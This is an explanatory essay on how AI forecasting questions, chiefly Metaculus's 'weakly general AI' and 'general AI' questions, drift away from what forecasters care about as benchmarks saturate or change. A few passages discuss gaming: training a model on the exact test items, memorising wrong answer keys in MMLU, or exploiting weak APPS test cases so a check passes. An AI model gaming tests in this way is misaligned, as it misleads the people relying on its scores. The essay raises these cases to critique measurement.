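# When AI forecasting questions stop measuring what forecasters care about

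## What a forecasting question measures and what its readers want to know

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding the answer. People submit probabilities and receive a score once the outcome is known. Intelligence agencies have run tournaments of such questions, and public websites host them. Many of the questions are about artificial intelligence (AI).

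People who read AI forecasts mostly want to know when AI will match humans across the board, do research without help, or remake the economy. Nobody can grade a forecast of events defined this loosely, so question writers ask about something they can check, such as a test score or a medal. They hope this result will arrive at the same time as the event readers care about, but sometimes it doesn't.

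### The parts of a question

Metaculus is a public forecasting website that hosts some of the best-known AI questions. Each question has a title, which is the line most people see, followed by background and the resolution criteria, the written conditions under which the platform settles the question. Metaculus' *QUESTION TEMPLATE* also has fields for the sources the platform will use, optional fine print, and two dates. Forecasting stops at the close date, which normally falls before anyone expects to know the outcome, and the platform settles the question at the resolve date. The resolution mechanism is the set of people, tests and announcements the platform relies on to settle the question.

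Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise writers to move long, complicated details into the fine print. This keeps a question readable, but in a question about AI it may also put much of the definition where few people look.

Each forecaster enters a probability or, when the question is about a date, spreads probability over possible dates. The platform then combines the entries. Newspapers and blog posts usually quote the community median, the date or value that splits the combined forecast in half. A community median of 2032 means that the crowd thinks the event is as likely to come before 2032 as after it.

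*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the Brier score, which grades a forecast by squaring its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Metaculus bases its scores on a logarithmic rule, which gives minus infinity to a forecaster who put 0% on something that happened (*Scores FAQ*). Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by entering the probability they really believe.

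Scoring rules compare a forecast only with the question's resolution, so a forecaster gets no credit for correctly understanding the question's purpose.

### Why platforms settle for proxies

The target is the outcome that forecasters and their readers care about, and the proxy is the checkable event or number that a question uses in its place.

Forecasting platforms use proxies because the target is usually stated too loosely to score directly. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. A pundit whose prediction fails can also claim that the event almost happened or is only late. This problem is severe in predictions about AI. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) among the terms too ambiguous to use without a definition,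 so someone who predicts AGI "soon" without defining it commits to very little.

Using a proxy is not a flaw in itself. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a market on a presidential election that pays out based on credible media reports, which nobody minds because the reports nearly always match the election result. It calls a question misaligned when its letter and spirit diverge, and treats misalignment as a matter of degree.

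Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the Good Judgment Project, winner of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, gave the classic account of why this divergence is hard to avoid. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described "a tradeoff between rigor and relevance". A rigorous question is one that people can settle within a set time and without arguing about the result. Forecasters say such a question passes the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without first asking what the words mean. A relevant question bears on what policymakers worry about, such as the stability of the Eurozone, Vladimir Putin's intentions or the robustness of the Chinese economy. Tournaments can't use those topics as questions, so they use something like the yield on Spanish bonds, and Tetlock conceded that people may then object that Spanish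 bond yields reveal little about the Eurozone. He also reported critics' complaint that tournaments resemble the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

Tetlock's remedy was the question cluster. To judge whether China is becoming more aggressive, forecasters would answer many small questions (on clashes with Japan around contested islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending), and each answer would slightly shift the overall judgment. Margaret Levi, who was in the audience, objected that such events might not add up to anything, since each could have its own local cause. Tetlock agreed that they need not add up and said they would only shift the odds. AI tests can have the opposite problem, a shared cause. If the same training method is enough to solve five exam-style tests, readers learn roughly as much from all five as they would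 from one. Tetlock also said in 2015 that nobody had yet built clusters on a large and systematic scale.

### Construct validity and five kinds of gap

Psychologists faced this problem long before forecasters did, because they can't measure intelligence or anxiety directly either. They call what they want to measure the construct, which corresponds to the target here. Construct validity is how well an instrument measures what its makers say it measures. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies the idea to tests of AI systems and splits it into parts that can be checked. Content validity is how well the test samples the whole ability, rather than only the part that is easy to score. Criterion validity is how well scores correlate with some outside measure of the ability, such as performance in real use. Scores on a good test should also correlate with those on tests of related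 abilities, but not with those on tests of unrelated ones.

The criterion validity of a forecasting question is hard to check. A psychologist can give a test to a thousand people and see who does well later, but a question about the first machine to pass some test resolves only once, and its validity stays unknown until the target itself has arrived or plainly failed to. Most of the checking therefore has to happen in advance, by considering how the question's resolution could diverge from the target, which can happen in at least five ways.

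- The proxy becomes easy for reasons unrelated to the target. Caban cites an audit of AI benchmarks in which agents that did nothing at all passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.
- The proxy stays hard for reasons unrelated to the target. *Best practices for question writing* imagines a forecast of the first superhuman player of the video game Angry Birds, where the date depends mostly on whether anybody with money and competence bothers to try.
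- An uneven capability profile, a mix of abilities far above and far below human level, splits a milestone that people had thought single. "Self-driving cars" turned out to cover both robotaxis in mapped areas and cars that can drive anywhere.
- Forecasters predict how somebody will settle the question. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, turned an expert's idea, the arrival of advanced, planning, strategically aware AI, into a question about whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that it exists.
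- Readers take the title for the criteria. Tetlock's forecasters made the same slip when asked whether medical teams would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains: some of them answered the question "did Israel kill Arafat?"

AI can look more advanced than it is when a question's proxy is too easy to meet, or less advanced when the proxy is too hard. When AI is much better at some abilities than others, the error can go either way, depending on which ability the question writer picked. People can also misread a question's title, whether or not AI has changed. The polonium case shows that this mistake can also lower a forecaster's score, because the teams did find evidence of polonium, and forecasters who had asked how else it could have got there were better placed to predict that.

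Careful drafting can prevent some of these mismatches. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators confirm that the headline claims neither more nor less than the criteria. The choice of threshold also matters. *Best practices for question writing* warns that asking when machines could do 100% of jobs may get a very different answer from asking about 99.999%, since a few odd occupations ("underwater basket weaving") could be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. For each candidate wording, McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers think up false positives, where the criteria would be met without the intended event, and false negatives, where the event would happen without meeting the criteria.

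Other gaps are hard to close with better wording. Suppose someone writes a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea will kill anyone, intending it as a sign of military tension. If a battleship accidentally runs over a fishing boat and someone dies, the answer is yes as the question is written. A platform could instead let an arbiter rule by the spirit of the question. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives this as one of two usual treatments for unclear cases, the other being to void the question. In a discussion of *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, one participant said Metaculus leans strongly towards rules. Ruling by spirit would solve the fishing boat problem, but it is hard to see how to do so without giving forecasters a reason to study the arbiter, which is another of the five gaps.

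### Drift, with numbers

Drift is a change over time in how much a proxy reveals about its target, and it can turn a good proxy into a poor one before the question resolves. AI questions are especially prone to drift because many stay open for years, while the tests they rely on become outdated quickly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

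Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much damage drift can do. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Say the target is that AI is generally capable by some date, and a reader gives it 20%. The proxy is a test. If the target holds, AI passes the test 90% of the time. If it doesn't hold, AI still passes 30% of the time. Now picture 100 possible futures. The target holds in 20 of them, and 18 of those contain a pass. Of the other 80, 24 contain a pass as well. So 42 futures contain a pass, the target holds in 18 of the 42, and the reader who learns of a pass should move from 20% to about 43%:

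P(target | pass) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

Now suppose the test has become easy, perhaps because developers trained on similar material, though the question's wording hasn't changed. AI passes in 64 of the 80 futures where the target doesn't hold, or 80% of them. The target holds in 18 of the 82 futures with a pass, so a pass raises the reader's probability that it holds from 20% to about 22%.

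The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It has fallen from 3 (90 against 30) to 1.125 (90 against 80), and at 1 a pass would carry no information. Tetlock wanted the two sides of a policy debate to state such ratios in advance, by saying how likely a given event would be if their own view were right and how likely it would be if the rival view were right.

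The consequence is worse for anyone who watches the forecast and not the result. A well-calibrated crowd would have put the chance of a pass at 42% before the test became easy and at 82% afterwards, while the probability of the target, general AI, stayed at 20%. A reader who treated the forecast as the probability of general AI would think it had become almost twice as likely, even though the forecasters had made no error.

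### Scoring the question instead of the forecaster

If forecasts can have scores, so can questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group on forecasting methods, has a measure for this called value of information. It captures how far the answer to a question would move a person's belief about an "ultimate question", in other words about the target. McCaslin and colleagues compute it in three steps. Ask the forecaster for the probability of the target now, and again on the assumption that the proxy event happens and on the assumption that it doesn't. Measure how far each revised belief lies from the present one, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Average the two distances, weighting each by how likely the forecaster thinks that answer is:

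VOI = P(yes) × KL(belief after yes, belief now) + P(no) × KL(belief after no, belief now)

The weighting gives a low score to an event that would have enormous effects but has almost no chance of happening. Someone who is already nearly certain about the target has little left to learn, so the researchers also divide the score by the highest value possible for that person. The result is the percentage of the person's uncertainty about the target that the question would remove on average.

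The table applies this formula to the invented test above and to a version of it that AI now rarely passes even when the target holds.

| State of the test | Pass rate if target holds | Pass rate otherwise | Forecast of a pass | Target after a pass | Target after a failure | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 90% | 30% | 42% | 43% | 3% | about 25% |
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 82% | 22% | 11% | about 1% |
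| Stubborn | 30% | 10% | 14% | 43% | 16% | about 5% |

The easy test has lost nearly all its value as evidence. A pass on the stubborn test would mean as much as ever, but passes are rare, and a failure only lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to 16%. Continued failure by AI is weak evidence when a test is hard for reasons unrelated to what the reader wants to know.

FRI tried the measure on real questions, with human extinction caused by AI before 2100 as the target. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with top records on short-run questions in scored tournaments, and wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then supplied the probabilities. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor's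 bet on whether a machine will pass a Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation, scored 0.27% of the maximum. A question about parity between human and machine intelligence scored 0.14%. Even the best new question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response, scored only 6.34%.

The popular questions may still have been good despite those low scores. McCaslin and colleagues point out that such questions often matter more in themselves than as indicators of something else, and a Turing test could be a poor indicator of extinction risk but a good one of general capability. The sample was also tiny, and the forecasters answered very fast. The measure records what people *expect* to learn, so it is only as good as their guesses about how the proxy and target are related, and it becomes outdated as the proxy drifts. FRI has since put its ultimate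 question on Metaculus with four of the most informative indicators, and asks for forecasts of the target conditional on each. Anyone can therefore recompute the scores as forecasts change, though the series runs until 2100.

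## Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question and its four tests

Anthony (2020), whom Metaculus lists by first name only, opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020. Forecasters predict the date of the first AI system with some general ability. About 1,700 people had entered forecasts by October 2025, and the question can stay open until 2200.

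The question is meant to forecast when a machine will be able to do the same general-purpose reasoning as people. Its background section contrasts this with narrow systems that recognise images or translate text. Researchers disagreed widely about when such a machine would arrive. In one survey, half gave even odds of it arriving by 2040, while a fifth thought the odds wouldn't be even until 2100 or later. Anthony hoped a crowd of forecasters could narrow this range, but they needed a definition to forecast against. An early version of the text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, says that AGI is hard to define precisely and relies on established benchmarks instead. It calls the resulting standard "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than the one in a separate question about machines matching humans in an adversarial test.

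Under the criteria, one software system has to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots that pass as human
- score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense about ambiguous sentences
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, from images of the pages alone (in 2016 this took a score of 600 out of 800)
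- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A system reaches the milestone only if it meets every condition. It must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd sentence, or report its progress and name objects while it plays a video game. Anthony added this requirement to rule out a bundle of separate programs, each specialised for one test.

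Developers can settle the question by demonstrating such a system, or by credibly stating that an existing one could pass all four tests. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day the public could first read or hear about the system and its capabilities, even if the panel rules much later.

### Why the tests looked like signs of generality in 2020

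When Anthony wrote the question, a different program led on each of these tasks. The best game-playing programs couldn't talk, and the best language programs couldn't play games or read a page of geometry. No existing program could do everything on the list, so it was reasonable to think that the developers of one that could must have found something general.

The judge in a Turing test can raise any topic in the conversation, so a machine with one conspicuous weakness should lose.

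A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they know something about the world. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Researchers hoped that a program would need common sense to get such sentences right. Winogrande, the criteria's example of a robust version, is a much larger set designed to exclude sentences whose answers a program could guess from word associations.

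The SAT condition tested both school mathematics and reading, because a system given only images of the pages had to interpret the diagrams as well as solve the problems.

Montezuma's Revenge tested exploration. The player moves through an underground maze of ladders, ropes and locked doors, and has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Many game-playing programs learn by trial and error and repeat whatever earned points, so a program that never scores has nothing to learn from. DeepMind's Atari program of 2015 played many other games well but scored zero on this one. The 100-hour limit also tested learning speed, because these programs usually need far more practice than people do.

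Forecasters had expected the game to be solved quickly. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) drew 90 forecasters. Their last estimate before the question closed in August 2018 was June 2019. In January 2020, the game was a current research problem, and solving it looked like a sign of progress in learning generally.

### How the wording changed

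The question's title and SAT condition have both changed since 2020. The early title referred to the date of the first "Artificial General Intelligence" system. The new one was in use by January 2023, when Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) linked to the question. "Weakly general" describes the criteria better and should make readers less likely to think the question is about machines that can do any human job.

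The SAT condition originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Developers could also train on other mathematics problems that were arguably distinct from SAT exams. The limit remained in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a copy of the question that has the new title and went online in March 2023, although it is dated 2020. Forecasters were still arguing about the limit in 2024, but it is missing from copies from 2026, so Metaculus probably dropped it between those years.

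The limit was meant to stop a system from passing by recalling memorised test questions. It became unworkable once developers began to train language models on large parts of the web, which contain many old SAT papers, and stopped publishing what was in the training data. In a market on the same milestone at Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, titled *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet that every current language model had SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and that nobody would remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Read literally, the limit would have disqualified almost any leading model, however good it was at mathematics.

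Dropping the limit removed that obstacle, but it also removed the protection against memorisation and made the event easier to achieve. People forecasting in 2021 and 2026 were therefore forecasting slightly different events, so part of any shift towards earlier dates could come from the edit. The edit probably had little effect on the median, because few forecasters seem to have regarded the SAT as the main obstacle.

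### Common sense and school mathematics

On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, posted that models had met every condition except the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited OpenAI's GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, its GPT-4 with the SAT and its GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. Blockchain.News warned that independent confirmation varied from test to test.

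Mollick lists a different model for each test, but the criteria require one system to pass all four. This may not matter much, since newer models can usually do what older ones did. The bigger problem is that several of the results don't meet the conditions as written.

OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd sentences and about 78% on Winogrande, the robust version. OpenAI also found 132 of the 273 original sentences in the model's training data, though in a different format, so memorisation may have raised its score on them slightly. GPT-3 narrowly missed the threshold on the original sentences and missed it by a wide margin on Winogrande. GPT-4 came closer in 2023, with 87.5% on Winogrande.

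Current models would very likely pass the Winograd test. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay from early 2025 about testing an OpenAI agent on games, already treated this condition as "long since saturated". GPT-3 had no special module for common sense, but it became better at Winograd sentences as it learned to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Few people expected models to pass this way when researchers devised the test. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities than people assumed in 2020, though this doesn't make the ability fake. A trader in the Manifold market similarly remarked that language models did surprisingly well on tests in general while struggling in actual deployment.

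GPT-4 scored well above the SAT threshold. When OpenAI announced the model in March 2023, it reported a mathematics score of 700 out of 800, at about the 89th percentile. (The threshold is the 75th percentile, which ranks a score against those of students, although Blockchain.News describes it as 75%.) OpenAI supplied the questions as text, with images where needed, whereas the criteria allow only images of the pages. The original limit on training data would also have been a problem, because nobody outside OpenAI could count the SAT exams in GPT-4's training data. Models that read whole pages are now common and that limit has been removed, so there is little reason to doubt that a current model meets the condition.

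### The Turing test

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) works out from the contest's 2018 rules what winning a silver medal would have required. A preliminary round of 20 fixed questions, with no follow-up, selected the finalists. The final had four judges, four bots, four humans and four rounds. In each round, a judge had 25 minutes to question one bot and one human by instant message. A bot that fooled half the judges would win silver, but none ever did. The 2018 winner, Mitsuku, took the bronze medal, which went to the best entry whether or not it fooled any judges.

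The contest ran once more in 2019, in a very different format without judges, and then ended. Metaculus users opened a question about it in 2021, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*. It drew five forecasters, whose median was July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous about a month after it opened. The "weakly general" question has stayed open because its criteria call for a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but they don't specify who would run such a test or how closely it would have to follow the old rules.

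The best-known candidate is an experiment published in 2025 by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Students and paid online participants chatted with a person and a model at the same time, then decided which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a human character, and 36% of the time when they hadn't. A trader on *AGI When?*, a Manifold market about a high-quality Turing test, welcomed the result as strong evidence but pointed out that the conversations lasted five minutes, while the market requires at least two hours.

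| | Loebner final, 2018 | Jones and Bergen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for questions | 25 minutes per round | 5 minutes per round |
| Judges | Four experts | Students and paid online participants |
| Standard for passing | Fool half the judges | Judges pick the model as human at least as often as chance |
| Best result | Bronze medal for Mitsuku | GPT-4.5 picked as human 73% of the time |

If GPT-4.5 also fooled Loebner judges 73% of the time, it would be a strong favourite for the silver medal. Assuming the four judges decide independently, it would fool at least two of them, enough to win, about 94% of the time. If longer and more expert questioning lowered its rate to 20%, it would win only about 18% of the time. The five-minute experiment doesn't show which rate is closer to the one GPT-4.5 would achieve against Loebner judges.

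The word "reliably" in the criteria is also hard to apply. If a bot imitated a human perfectly, every judge would have to guess, and the bot would miss the medal whenever it fooled fewer than two of them. This would happen in five of the 16 equally likely sets of verdicts, or 31% of the time. The criteria don't specify how many contests a system needs to win, so whoever applies them will have to decide.

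Judges also matter because a good one looks for weaknesses. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* considers the Turing test the hardest of the conditions because it is the only one with an opponent. It reports that in 2023 even an unpractised judge could usually tell a person from a bot within two minutes. GPT-4.5's result suggests that this had stopped being true by 2025, at least for a model with the right instructions. Metaculus' administrators interpret the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because Loebner judges put Winograd sentences to the bots. Jones and Bergen's experiment doesn't clearly meet that standard, so Mollick's claim that GPT-4.5 passed the Loebner condition is too strong.

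Forecasters have been divided too. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* was closed and awaiting resolution, with 791 forecasters and a forecast of 60%. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) sets a tougher standard. Its median in October 2025 was May 2029, about a year and a half later than the median for the whole "weakly general" question. Forecasters evidently expect Metaculus to accept an easier test than the long one.

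A Turing test may also be a poor measure of general ability, because a contestant has to hide any talent that a human wouldn't have. Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot Mitsuku, observed that a bot seems less human if it knows the exact population of Norway than if it has no idea. Commercial chatbots have another handicap, since a judge can ask for help with chemical weapons and look for a polite refusal. Developers could probably train most of these habits away, but the question requires a system that actually passes, and a company selling an assistant has little reason to build one that pretends to be a person. A very capable model might therefore fail for years because nobody has tried to make it pass.

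### Montezuma's Revenge

Specialised programs had beaten much of the game before the question opened. The best known, Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber presented in 2018, got past the first level. It kept an archive of the places it had reached, returned to a promising one by restoring a saved copy of the game, and explored from there. This solved the problem of scarce rewards, because the program no longer had to repeat a long series of lucky moves before trying something new. A second stage of training then taught a neural network to play the best routes without saved games.

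Go-Explore would fail the question's limit of 100 hours of play. At the Atari's 60 frames per second, that is about 22 million frames, and Go-Explore used billions. It also couldn't hold a conversation or solve an SAT problem. A later Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), sets a limit of 30 minutes. In August 2025 it was still open, with a median forecast of February 2026.

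Language models, by contrast, can discuss the game and have probably read guides to it, but until recently they were poor at following a moving picture and pressing the right button in time. In early 2025, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, on a simplified platform game roughly as complex as the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Operator worked out what most of the objects were for but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving up. It won after about ten minutes, once the author had told it to keep pressing the button. The author concluded that Operator met the game condition "per its original intention", but conceded that the real game's visuals and controls were far beyond it.

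That conclusion is too generous. The original intention included learning from the screen with standard controls, but Operator needed a person to tell it what was happening on the screen. The experiment is better evidence that a model can reason well enough for a game and still be unable to play it.

Opinion about language models and games has had to change quickly since then. In April 2026 Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reported an argument by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has never seen, and that game programs trained by trial and error can break down after small changes to a game's design. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, under the standard set-up used by ARC Prize, which runs the test. *OpenAI's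 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes how the model kept compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it made up as it played. Keeping track of a half-explored map in this way is much of what Montezuma's Revenge demands.

Astra has also completed Portal, a commercial three-dimensional puzzle game. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze connected the model to the game. The run took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost about $571 at list prices. CozyBlaze's software paused the game while Astra was thinking and gave the model the player's position as well as screenshots.

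The same set-up on Montezuma's Revenge would break the rule that the system learns from visual input alone, because it includes position data. It is less clear whether paused time would count, because "the equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play could mean time on the game's clock or actual elapsed time. The criteria also don't cover what a model has read. In 2020, "learn" described a program that started with no knowledge of the game, but a language model may have seen a walkthrough in training and need hardly any practice.

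Joey Krug reportedly ran Astra on Montezuma's Revenge in September 2026 and had doubts about whether the run met the question's detailed requirements. The reports are second-hand, and such reports have also conflicted about who was responsible for the Portal run, so they don't establish that Astra met the condition. Still, after Portal and ARC-AGI-3, it would be surprising if a leading model couldn't meet it with modest effort.

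### Was an old game the only thing in the way?

Mollick's post and the Operator essay both present the game as the last obstacle, and the essay says the question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020. If they are right, we can infer almost nothing about general ability from the question still being open. Companies that train language models have little commercial reason to care about a 1980s Atari game, and a late success would resemble the Angry Birds example, where the date depends on whether somebody bothers to try.

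Other forecasters saw different obstacles and disagreed about which requirements were still unmet. One trader in the Manifold market considered every task done except the Turing test, which he called trivial, and the "unified" requirement, which he called somewhat subjective. Another replied that nobody had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree. A third bet against the milestone because of both the game and the "unified" requirement.

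The case for the Turing test is fairly good. It is the only condition whose content isn't fixed in advance, so developers can't train on similar items. No published experiment has clearly met it, so Mollick should have counted at most two conditions as met, not three. But passing the test also depends on acting ability and on a company's willingness to build a system that poses as human, so continued failure is weak evidence that AI lacks general ability.

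The "unified" clause is a weaker test of general ability than its defenders suppose. They argue that a system that can do four such different things must be able to do many others. This was plausible in 2020, when joining a game player to a language program would have been an achievement. A modern language model already explains its answers, so it meets most of the clause. The clause also doesn't prohibit training for the tests. A company could train an existing model further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and recordings of Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network with no separate parts for each task, but it might be no better than before at anything else. Its explanations wouldn't have to be accurate, since the clause isn't meant to require introspection, according to the question's text.

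Nobody seems to have built such a model, and building one would achieve little beyond resolving the question, but the possibility shows that unity and generality are different properties. The clause could also exclude systems for poor reasons. If a model plays through software that pauses the game and stores its notes, a strict panel might judge it to be several parts cobbled together, even though people use tools and notebooks too.

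All four tests are also short, so an AI could pass them all and still be unable to complete a project that takes an office worker several weeks. Conversely, an AI could do valuable research but fail the Turing test because it refuses to lie about being a machine. The question can therefore resolve too early or too late as a measure of general ability. Resolving too late is now the more likely error because some conditions are still in dispute.

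Metaculus does not appear to have resolved the question. A later listing, with 682 comments compared with 617 on 20 June 2026, shows it still open, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027 and a 25% chance of a date before 23 September 2026. Such early dates make sense under the rules because a developer could still make a credible claim about a model it has already announced, and the panel could then choose the date of that announcement.

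## Metaculus's "general AI" question and its robotics requirement

A system could meet every condition of the "weakly general" question without touching a physical object. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, wrote a harder question that rules this out. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020, seven months after Anthony's question, and had 1,741 forecasters by August 2025.

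Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question, gives a full version of the criteria. One software system has to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read, using suitable robot hardware
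- average at least 90% across the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only its first answer to each.

The system must also be "unified", as in Anthony's question. For example, it must be able to report its progress and name objects while it builds the car. Like Anthony's question, this one can resolve through a demonstration, a developer's credible statement or a panel vote, but Barnett takes Anthony's place on the panel.

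According to the criteria, at least some humans can complete each task. But probably no single person could complete them all. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", which introduced the MMLU benchmark, estimates that specialists answering in their own subjects would average about 90%, so the knowledge condition alone requires a group of specialists.

### How the text changed

Barnett or Metaculus must have added or rewritten three of the criteria after forecasting began. One uses MMLU, which came out in September 2020, another uses APPS, which came out in May 2021, and the third describes its car as a "circa-2021" model. The earliest forecasts were therefore for a somewhat different event.

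Metaculus removed the requirement of 75% in every subject much later, sometime between 4 February 2025 and 26 February 2026. The blog post *Forecasting AGI* still quoted it on the first date, and the copy of the page that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* saved on the second has only the 90% average. Manifold's copy of the question includes the clause, but its stated rule is to resolve by Metaculus's criteria. A trader who reads only the copy would therefore forecast a stricter event than the one that will settle the market.

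The edit made the question easier, but there was a good reason to make it.

### Scoring 90% on a test with wrong answers

MMLU has about 14,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 averaged 44% on it in 2020, and OpenAI reported 92.3% for its o1 model in 2024, so systems have been able to meet the 90% condition for about two years.

Some of the remaining errors are caused by faults in the test. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 of the questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.5% of all the questions in the test are faulty. Some have the wrong answer in the key, and others are unclear or have more than one correct option. They found problems with 57 of the 100 virology questions.

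If a share *e* of the questions are like these, where correct answers are marked wrong, a system that knows everything can honestly score at most 1 − *e*. To score 90% overall, a system has to get 0.9 / (1 − *e*) of the sound questions right.

| Share of faulty questions | Best honest score | Accuracy needed on sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 3% | 97% | 92.8% |
| 6.5% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
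| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 12% | 88% | impossible |

A system will match the answer key on some faulty questions by luck. If it matches a quarter of them, as random guessing among four options would, it must answer about 94.5% of the sound questions correctly to meet the 90% condition on MMLU. This is stricter than it looks but still achievable. A score of 98%, however, would suggest that the system had memorised the key.

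The clause that Metaculus removed was a bigger problem. A system that answered all 43 sound virology questions correctly would still have had to match the answer key on 32 of the 57 faulty ones to reach 75%. The most reliable way to do this is to memorise wrong answers, so a system with perfect knowledge of virology might never have passed. The question is better without the clause, and this problem may well be why Metaculus dropped it.

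Developers now seldom report MMLU scores because the leading models are close to the maximum score. They tend to use harder or translated versions instead. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) covers only the ability that MMLU tests. It was still open in November 2025, with 91 forecasters and a median of 5 January 2026. A quarter of the forecast probability was on dates before 2025. Either some forecasters thought a system had already passed and were waiting for Metaculus to resolve the question, or they had entered their forecasts long before and never updated them.

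APPS has 10,000 problems from programming websites, divided into three difficulty levels, with "interview" in the middle. A problem counts as solved only if the program passes every test case. When researchers introduced APPS in 2021, every model they tried solved fewer than 1% of the interview problems.

Current models would do far better on APPS interview problems. In *Import AI 466*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a test by two outside groups, Epoch AI and METR, in which models have to rebuild a piece of software without seeing its source code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished one such job in 14 hours, and the test's makers think it would take a person between two and 17 weeks. An interview problem is tiny by comparison. However, developers rarely publish APPS results for new models because they have moved on to newer coding tests.

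Some test cases in APPS are too weak to catch incorrect programs. In 2022, the DeepMind researchers who built the coding system AlphaCode examined a sample of programs that had passed and judged about 60% of them incorrect. The share would probably be lower for a strong model, because more of a weak model's passes are flukes. Other test cases can reject correct programs, for instance when a problem has several right answers and the test accepts only one. If this happens on more than 10% of the interview problems, no system can reach 90% without gaming the tests. To find out, someone would have to run a strong model on the whole set and inspect its failures by hand, and no company has much to gain from paying for that.

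A commenter on Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* pointed out that a year in which nobody attempts a qualifying test doesn't show that AI would have failed it. The commenter thought a criterion that depends on someone attempting the test might still be valid but would be less informative as a sign of AGI. This matters less than it could in Barnett's question, because a developer can credibly state that its system meets the conditions without publishing any scores. But the statement has to cover all four conditions, so no company can make it until it is confident about the car and the Turing test.

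### Two hours of messages, photos and recordings

Nobody appears to have published a test that meets the conversation requirement. GPT-4.5's success with human judges came in five-minute conversations in text.

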